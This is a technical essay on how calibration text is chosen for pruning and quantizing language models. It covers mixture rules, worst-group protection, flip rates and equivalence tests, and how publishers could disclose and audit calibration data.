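ZipCal beat random sampling in 24 of 33 comparisons on an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, but most of the gains were small. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 points with Wanda at 25% sparsity, 0.9 with 4-bit GPTQ and 0.6 with 4-bit AWQ. About three-quarters of the GPTQ gain came from one of the eleven tests, ANLI, where the score rose from 46.5% to 53.9%. ZipCal's average accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below COLA's to 0.9 above it, so its main advantage over COLA is speed.

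Monaco and colleagues also combine texts from several subject areas. They run ZipCal on each area separately, then choose a final set whose members are as unlike one another as possible. With Wanda on Llama, this beat COLA by 2.0 points on average, but that average includes a set of exam questions on which the pruned model scored 76.4% and the original scored 62.3%. Pruning shouldn't add that much knowledge, and without that test the average gain is 0.8 points.

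Someone still has to choose the corpora ZipCal searches, and its formula favours some texts over others. It favours long texts because they contain more different words. When Monaco and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens, ZipCal fell 2.9 points behind COLA with Wanda, although it stayed ahead with AWQ. The formula also represents rare tokens better at the expense of common ones, and it gives every new token the same value, whether it belongs to a drug name or a misspelling.

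### Choosing texts for a declared purpose

The opposite approach is to say openly what the compressed model should preserve and choose calibration texts that help preserve it. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) want the compressed model to be unsure about the same questions as the original. Suppose the original gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the compressed model gives them 95% and 5%. The chosen answer is the same, but a program that refers doubtful cases to a person would no longer refer this one.

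Their method, Doubt-Preserving Quantization (DPQ), starts by running the original model on about 1,000 candidate questions and giving each a doubt score

b = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of its two favourite answers. A share r of the calibration set comes from the questions with the highest scores, and the rest is ordinary text and random questions. GPTQ then runs as usual.

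No single share of doubtful cases in the calibration mixture suits every purpose. Suppose that doubtful cases make up a share r of the mixture and a share θ of the cases that matter to the user, and that doubtful and ordinary cases don't overlap. The mismatch between calibration and use is then |θ − r|, which limits how far the loss in use can differ from the loss on the calibration mixture. This limit is tightest when r = θ, so users with different values of θ need different mixtures.

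The tests covered eight models at 4 bits. On SQuAD2, where the model must judge whether a passage answers a question, the version calibrated on Wikipedia agreed with the original 74.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 82.7% with random questions as calibration text and to 85.0% when 75% of the questions were doubtful, so much of the improvement came from using questions at all. Agreement also varied erratically with the share of doubtful questions. It was 81.0% with none, 81.4% at 50%, 85.0% at 75% and 80.8% at 100%, so some of the peak at 75% may be luck.

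On six other question sets, where every question had an answer, the 75% mixture did worse than the 50% one (81.8% agreement against 83.2%). The best agreement, 86.4%, came from NF4, a 4-bit format that doesn't use calibration text, though it did less well on some other measures of confidence. DPQ also copies the original model's confidence whether or not that confidence was justified, so it doesn't settle whether preserving it is the right goal.

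### Rules for setting a mixture

A publisher who serves several kinds of user can combine texts for all of them, but needs a rule for how much each kind counts. The two-weight example shows how far the results of such rules can differ. Deleting the first weight mainly harms prose, and deleting the second mainly harms code (see the errors in the last two rows of the table). Suppose 80% of the model's use is prose.

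| Rule | Cost of deleting the first | Cost of deleting the second | Weight deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match expected use | 20.2 | 14.8 | Second |
| Weight both groups equally | 13 | 33.3 | First |
| Minimise the worst group's loss | 25 | 64 | First |
| Protect prose first | 25 | 2.56 | Second |
| Protect code first | 1 | 64 | First |

The usual advice is to match the calibration data to expected use, which gives the lowest total error if the usage figures are right. In practice, matching is less reliable than this suggests. Monaco and colleagues found that calibrating on the same kind of task as the test often wasn't best, and that models sometimes did better on a Spanish exam after calibration on Chinese than on Spanish. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) cites an earlier finding that pruning with text from the intended task doesn't always beat pruning with generic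 text. Other researchers measured large gains from matching for code and mathematics, but mostly at much heavier compression.

Equal weighting needs no usage figures and tolerates some imprecision, since Xu and colleagues found that moderate changes to their equal mixture moved average retention by no more than 1.5 points. Their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity also show that different rules can favor different mixtures. The equal mixture gave the highest average, but IGSP did slightly better on the weakest ability, mathematics (39.4% retained instead of 37.8%). Someone who put code first would choose the mixture with extra code.

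A priority rule first sets a limit for a named behaviour, then chooses the version with the lowest average loss among those that meet it. For example, the limit might be that the refusal rate can fall by no more than one percentage point. This suits behaviours that are rare in use but serious when they fail. It also doesn't require filling the calibration set with refusals, which could damage the model's other behaviours.

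### Protecting the worst-off group

The worst-case rule is harder to apply than the table suggests, because changing the shares of a mixture may not be enough. Suppose the program in the example could also round both weights coarsely, with an error of 22 on prose and 22 on code. The worst-case rule would pick this option, since 22 is less than 25, but no mixture would lead the program to choose it. Deleting the first weight gives a lower average error than rounding whenever prose makes up less than 87.5% of the text, and deleting the second does whenever prose makes up more than about 68%, so at least one deletion is better than rounding for every mixture.

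Zhang (2026), in *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, similarly points out that an average can hide how damage is spread across groups. If one option does damage of 4, 0, 0 and 0 to four groups and another does 1, 1, 1 and 1, both average 1, so a program that keeps only the average can't distinguish them. It has to measure each group separately. Even so, simply balancing the groups helped when Zhang pruned Llama-3.2-3B. Compared with C4, using equal amounts of general text, Haskell code, questions about obscure facts and safety-related text reduced the damage to the worst-affected group by 21.7% with Wanda and 31.5% with SparseGPT.

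Trying to protect the worst group at every step gave worse results in one experiment. Zhang removed a quarter of the experts from the model OLMoE in four rounds, making one version by choosing the option with the lowest average divergence from the original in each round, and another by choosing the option with the lowest divergence in the worst group. On new text, the worst-group version diverged more for all four groups, and its worst-group divergence was 0.519, compared with 0.391 for the version that used averages. It had done marginally better on the texts used for the search, but its two worst groups were almost tied there, and a different group was worst on new text. This was one run on one model, but a rule based only on the worst result is sensitive to noise, because a single unlucky sample can change which group is worst.

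Another version of the rule names no groups. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, protect against any moderate change in the activations. They minimise

tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) + α max ‖ΔW u‖²

where the maximum is over directions u of limited length and α sets how large a change to guard against. They usually allow u to be longer in directions that the calibration text uses little, because errors there have had the least chance to show up.

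Zhao and colleagues' method raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 54.6% when applied after 2-bit GPTQ on a 70-billion-weight Llama. It helps guard against an unrepresentative sample, but it doesn't decide which people to protect. The worst direction it targets may not correspond to anything people write, and Swahili speakers may need protection in several directions at once. Zhao and colleagues also chose their settings using samples from the Pile.

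### What measurement can't settle

Better tests can show how much each group loses under each option, but not who should count as a group. Suppose a publisher counts prose and code equally, and so deletes the first weight. A colleague objects that news, fiction, letters and reports are different uses, each of which loses as much as prose does under either option. If these four and code count equally, prose again makes up 80% of the total, and the program deletes the second weight, even though the measurements haven't changed.

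Usage figures have a similar problem. They leave out people who gave up on a model because it handled their language badly. A publisher of downloadable models may not see any prompts. Some of the people affected by a model also aren't its users. When a model refuses to help a user poison someone, it protects the intended victim against the user's wishes.

The other open question is how much average quality to give up for a minority. At 80% prose, protecting code users raises the average error from 14.8 to 20.2, or by 36%. At 95% prose, it raises the average error from 5.6 to 23.8, more than fourfold. The worst-case rule requires this protection in both cases, and would even if only one user in a million wrote code. Few people would accept that, but few would accept ignoring every small group either. A publisher could compromise by minimising the worst loss among options that raise the average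 error by no more than, say, 50%, which would protect code users in the first case but not in the second. Benchmarks can't determine that limit because it is a judgement about fairness.

How to measure a loss is also a value choice. When Qwen2.5-3B was compressed to 3 bits, English lost the most points on a multilingual exam, but Korean lost the largest share of its margin over random guessing. The worst-case rule would therefore protect English speakers if losses are measured in points, and Korean speakers if they are measured as a share of that margin.

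### When the rules hardly differ

At 4 bits and above, the choice of rule may make little practical difference. Jiang and colleagues' exam-based mixture, FragCal-DC, changed average accuracy at that precision by less than 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues' protection against changed activations added between 0.1 and 0.9 points in eight comparisons at 4 bits. If two rules both produce broad mixtures, and the resulting models differ by a fraction of a point, there is little reason to debate which rule to use.

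This is a good reply for average scores on English multiple-choice tests, but a weaker one for behaviour that depends on close decisions between possible outputs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 4-bit models disagreed with the originals on 15% to 26% of SQuAD2 questions, depending on the calibration text, although the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. A narrow calibration set can also do serious harm at 4 bits, as the 25-point drop on HellaSwag showed, so applying a priority rule by calibrating on only one kind of text could still go wrong.

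To preserve general ability at 4 bits, a publisher can use almost any broad calibration mixture and focus instead on testing refusals and other borderline decisions. People with spare memory can avoid most of the conflict by using more bits. For those whose computers can hold only a 2-bit or 3-bit version, the choice of rule may determine which tasks the model can still do.

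## How should the choice be disclosed and audited?

Publishers of compressed models rarely record enough for anyone to reproduce their files exactly, and they seldom release test results detailed enough for others to check. Some of this would be easy to fix. A publisher can describe the calibration text in a few lines, and a basic test can catch a completely broken file in about half a minute. Finding out whether the choice of text harmed a particular group of users takes much more work.

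### What publishers disclose now

Liu and Tsai examined one file from each of their 198 popular GGUF repositories to see whether an outsider could rebuild it bit for bit from what the publisher had recorded. An exact rebuild requires the full-precision weights, the importance matrix (if there was one), the version of the compression software and its build settings. None of the 198 repositories provided all of this, but 148 lacked only information about the software's version or build settings, for which the GGUF format has no standard field.

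The other 50 lacked retrievable full-precision weights, a retrievable importance matrix or both. Only 62 of the 198 files contained a record of an importance matrix. More of the files may have been made with one, because llama.cpp lets publishers remove the record.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of bartowski's repositories, which disclose more than most. They could rebuild only one from the model cards alone. The cards left out how many bits each part of the model used and how the software had rounded certain calculations. After adding those details, Liu and Tsai could rebuild seven.

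For these rebuilds, Liu and Tsai used the publisher's own importance matrix. When they recomputed the matrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B from the same text, with the same release of llama.cpp, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The values typically differed by only about 0.006%, but using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tables of numbers in the compressed file. Users would probably never notice such small changes, although Liu and Tsai didn't test this. But an outsider who wants to check the file exactly needs the matrix as well as the text.

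Publishers can already sign a model, which lets users confirm who released it and that nobody has altered it since. However, none of the signing and record-keeping specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires a publisher to tie an importance matrix to the file made with it. They propose a signed list of everything that went into the compression. Users could then confirm which matrix the publisher used, but not whether it was a good choice. For example, if a publisher computed the matrix entirely from English football reports, the file would pass verification even if the model were useless in Swahili.

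Optional disclosure would probably achieve little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that publishers had declared training datasets in Hugging Face metadata for only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on the site in August 2025. The paper studied licences, not calibration data, but there is little reason to expect publishers to fill in a calibration field more often.

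Information also gets lost as people reuse models. Jewitt and colleagues looked at 2,104 cases in which an application used a model with complete licence documents, and the application kept the model's copyright notice in only 121. A calibration record inside the compressed file would be harder to lose than one on a web page, and the compression software could write it automatically.

### Why equal scores can hide different answers

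*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 17 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. The claims came from method papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation, and 16 met the audit's rules. None of the 16 sources stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. None released the answers to individual questions on the tasks behind its claim, though three did so for other tasks.

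Five of the sources reported too little for Singh to judge whether their tests were large enough. Ten of the other 11 had used enough questions by Singh's estimate, which allowed a difference of two percentage points. Readers' inability to check the results was therefore a bigger problem than small tests. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

Individual answers matter because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, mostly from 2023-era models. At the median, 12% of answers switched between right and wrong, while accuracy moved by only 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

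Newer compressed models in the collection changed fewer answers, a median of 4.8%, but the average still understated the change by about the same factor. If calibration on English makes a model better at English questions and worse at Korean ones, the overall score may not change.

### Three tests on one example

Suppose an original model and its compressed version answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

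| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 640 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 55 | 245 |

The original model scores 70.0% and the compressed model 69.5%. The simplest measure to report with these scores is the flip rate, the share of answers that switched between right and wrong, which here is 115 out of 1,000, or 11.5%. The flip rate shows how much the model has changed, but not whether it has become worse.

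Some flips would happen without any compression. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when its request is processed alongside different requests. An auditor should therefore run the original model twice to see how many flips to expect.

McNemar's test measures the evidence that the compressed model is worse. It excludes the 885 questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If compression did no overall harm, each of the 115 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 60 going from right to wrong would then be about 35%, so this result is no evidence of harm. The chance of at least 70 doing so would be about 1%, so 70 worse answers and 45 better ones would have been good evidence of harm.

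Because both models answer the same questions, this test is much more sensitive than one that treats the two scores as independent. With enough questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of just 0.3 percentage points.

Failing to find harm doesn't show that there is none, since a test with ten questions would hardly ever find any. An equivalence test instead requires positive evidence that the two models are close. The auditor first declares a margin, say two points, and then checks whether the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely within it. In the example, the measured difference is −0.5 points, with a standard error of about

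√115 / 1,000 = 1.07 points

The usual 90% interval runs from −2.3 to +1.3 points, so the auditor can't claim that the models are within two points of each other. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from −1.7 to +0.7 points, and the auditor could make that claim.

The 1,000-question test therefore shows neither harm nor equivalence. About 71% of the comparisons that Singh collected were in the same position. To plan a large enough test, Singh uses the formula

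n = p × (2.49 / m)²

where n is the number of questions, p is the flip rate and m is the margin. With a flip rate of 12% and a margin of two points (0.02), this gives 1,855 questions. Halving the margin to one point raises it to 7,420.

Singh intends these numbers to give two equally accurate models an 80% chance of passing. They do if the test only has to show that the compressed model is no more than two points worse, which is usually what matters. If it also has to show that the model is no more than two points better, the chance falls to 60%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 39% more questions. Some of the ten claims that passed Singh's size check might not have enough questions for this stricter test.

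### Exact copies that didn't work

A file can also match its recipe and still be useless. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. The files covered 15 families of models that can write code. Patodiya gave each file 15 easy Python tasks, then gave the suspicious ones a full set of 164. Seven files, all 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights, solved no more than six of the 164.

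Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, without calibration text, and each time the weights exactly matched those in the library's files. The files were therefore not corrupted and would have passed a reproducibility check.

Patodiya tested whether the lack of calibration had caused the failures by adding an importance matrix while keeping the same original weights, software and number of bits in each part of the model. The table shows how many of the 164 tasks each of three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved.

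| Version | No calibration | Wikipedia text | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 0 | 106 | 113 |
| 3-bit, medium | 0 | 76 | 89 |
| 3-bit, large | 0 | 80 | 86 |

The library's 4-bit version solved 132. A fourth failing version, the smallest of the 3-bit files, solved between 13 and 30 with each calibration Patodiya tried. Using any calibration text at all mattered far more here than the choice of text, although Python code did somewhat better than Wikipedia each time. Part of the gain may instead come from llama.cpp changing how it searches for scales when it has an importance matrix.

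Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a smaller model in the same family, still worked after the same recipe without calibration. So even a complete record of how the library made its files would not have shown which ones would fail.

Patodiya first blamed the library for defective conversions after comparing its Qwen and Phi files with another publisher's calibrated ones. Rebuilding the files with the library's own recipe corrected this mistake. Measuring the effect of calibration text on a model likewise requires holding everything else fixed.

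### Recording the data

An audit of calibration data should begin with a record that someone else could use to repeat the calibration. An invented example might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | General assistant for users in East Africa |
| Sources | English and Swahili Wikipedia, public Python files, with dates |
| Share of tokens | 50% English prose, 30% Swahili prose, 20% code |
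| Sampling | 256 random passages of 2,048 tokens, seed 7 |
| Format | Plain text, no chat markers |
| Exact text | Hash of the tokens in order |
| Measurements | Importance matrix, published with its hash |
| Software | Version, build settings and bits used for each part |

It is practical to record which documents were chosen for a calibration set, along with hashes of their tokens. Singh did this for every calibration set in an experiment on GPTQ and AWQ. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code.

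The reported shares should be calculated from the tokens that the program actually used. Jiang and colleagues note that the number of text sequences in their calibration sets could differ from the number they requested, because it depended on how the software split and loaded the text.

A publisher who can't release the text, perhaps because it contains medical records, can still publish the rest of the table. Outsiders then can't check the shares, but an auditor who sees the text in confidence can use the hash to confirm that it is the right text.

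### Comparing versions of the model

The next step is to compress the model several times, with different random samples from the chosen source and at least one contrasting source. One sample is not enough because the results can depend on which sample is used. Singh compressed four models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using five samples of C4, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the better method depended on the sample. For one small Llama model, the MMLU score under GPTQ varied by 6.4 points across samples.

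That is far more variation than Williams and Aletras found in average scores at 4 bits, probably in part because averaging over 11 tests hides much of it. Averages over five samples were steadier. In six of Singh's eight combinations, the winner by average stayed the same in more than 95% of simulated repeats. But Singh doesn't claim that five samples are always enough.

Suppose a model averages 61% over five samples of the publisher's text and 64% over five samples of a contrasting text. If scores within each source typically vary by one point, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, and the gap is almost certainly real. If they vary by three points, the standard error is 1.9, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

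The contrasting text should differ in a way that could matter to users. C4 and Wikipedia are both English prose, so a publisher whose text is mostly English should try adding code or another language. A version made without calibration text is also worth including if the method allows one, since plain rounding can beat GPTQ when the calibration text is a poor match.

The auditor then compares each version with the full-precision model, question by question, using the same prompts and scoring rules. Scoring rules can change a score more than compression does. When Singh changed how a program extracted final answers from one model's output, the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the output was identical. The auditor should also test the file that people will download. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes an item on whether results came from a different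 version of the model than the released one.

### Testing each group

The auditor should report the results separately for each language, subject and safety behaviour. The auditor should also test refusals directly, because a compressed model's refusal rate can fall sharply while its quality scores stay the same or rise. The flip table works for refusals too, with "refused" and "answered" in place of "right" and "wrong".

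Auditing a refusal rate takes many test requests. Suppose a publisher promises that the rate will fall by no more than one percentage point, and 4% of responses flip between refusing and answering. By Singh's formula, an auditor would need about 2,500 harmful requests to check the promise. With 100 requests, the auditor could rule out only drops of more than about five points.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If compression harmed none of 20 languages, and the auditor ran an independent test on each at the usual 5% level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would appear to have got worse. The auditor should therefore use new questions to retest the group that seems worst off before reporting harm.

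Finally, the auditor should use the record to identify what the calibration text lacks, and test the model on some of those uses. Jiang and colleagues' exam questions helped mainly on matching tests, so a publisher who ran only those tests would have greatly overestimated the benefit. If the text contains no code or Korean, the auditor should ask the model to write programs and answer questions in Korean.

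None of the studies described here carried out this whole procedure. Their results support taking several samples, comparing individual answers and testing languages and safety behaviours separately. The contents of the record and the advice on contrasting text are inferences from those results. Using the record to choose tests is also an inference, because nobody has compared it with running a fixed set of tests on every model.

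### Edits, steering vectors and autoencoders

Much of this procedure carries over to other kinds of reference data, although researchers haven't tested it there as a whole.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit use their preservation corpus only through its second-moment matrix, so someone who edits a model can publish that matrix even if the text is private. For Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix would take about 0.4 gigabytes per edited layer. The auditor should compare the model's answers before and after the edits, and again as edits accumulate. The questions should include written mathematics and programs, because locality tests check only short facts.

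A contrast set for a steering vector is usually small enough to publish in full. The documentation should list the topics, languages and prompt lengths in each group, since any average difference between the groups becomes part of the vector. An auditor can rebuild the vector from a second set of examples and compare steered and unsteered answers. For a refusal vector, the test prompts should include harmless requests and kinds of harmful request that appear in neither set of examples.

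Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't change the model, so there are no before-and-after answers to compare. The record should list the training text, the number of tokens and features, the seed, and the prompts used to search for features. Training a second autoencoder on different text, and others with new seeds, would help show whether a feature is missing because of the text or by chance. The audit should also include the earlier check for a feature linked to a known and equally rare behaviour.

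### Who should do the work?

The basic checks take little time and storage. Patodiya's 15-task test took a median of 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, bartowski could test all 23 published versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B in under 12 minutes. Singh estimates that the individual answers to a benchmark with a few thousand questions take up a few megabytes.

A basic test catches only severe failures. Patodiya ran a longer test on 66 of the files that had passed the basic one, and none was completely broken. But the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the 15 easy tasks and only 10 of the 49 others, while a 4-bit version solved 28 of those 49.

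The full comparison takes much more computation, because using five samples from each of two sources means compressing the model ten times. For a model the size of GPT-3, that would take about 40 GPU-hours with GPTQ at the speed Frantar and colleagues reported, not counting testing. It would be unreasonable to expect a volunteer who publishes 23 versions of every new model to do this for each one. If a library required it, volunteers might stop publishing, and people with small computers would lose models they can run.

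Whoever compresses a model has to supply the record, because they may be the only one who knows which text they used. The compression software could fill in most of the record automatically. Liu and Tsai recommend that llama.cpp save its own version and build settings in every file, and llama.cpp could also save the hash of the importance matrix.

Model libraries are well placed to run the basic test because one test serves everyone who downloads the file. Patodiya proposes that they test files before publication, then calibrate or withhold any that fail. From August to October 2026, the official Ollama library distributed the five broken files that Patodiya rebuilt, without changing them or adding a warning.

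The comparisons that take the most work make the most sense for companies that develop models and teams that maintain compression software. A team that chooses a default calibration text could test it on several models and publish the results by language and subject, so that volunteers who use the default wouldn't have to repeat the tests. Such testing matters most for pruned models and models quantized to 2 or 3 bits.

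### Would tests alone be enough?

One reasonable objection to disclosure is that users care about what a model does, not which text its publisher used to calibrate it. The calibration record is a poor guide to behaviour. Calibrating Llama on Swahili made it worse at Swahili, and the broken Ollama files matched their recipe exactly. If users could have only one, thorough test results would be more useful than the calibration record.

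No set of tests covers everything people do with a model, so a record of the calibration data can help testers decide what else to check. A tester who knows that a publisher pruned a model using C4 has good reason to test its programming, even if every multiple-choice score looks normal. Without the record, the tester has to guess which of hundreds of languages and tasks the publisher left out.

Readers also need the record to interpret the test results. If the calibration text overlaps with the test questions, the scores can overstate how well the model handles new questions. Some of the calibration text that Jiang and colleagues used may have overlapped in this way. Outsiders can check for overlap only if they can see the text.

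When a test finds a problem, the record helps someone fix it. If a compressed model fails in Korean and its calibration text was all English, adding Korean is an obvious thing to try. If the text already contained plenty of Korean, the publisher should probably look at the compression method or use more bits.
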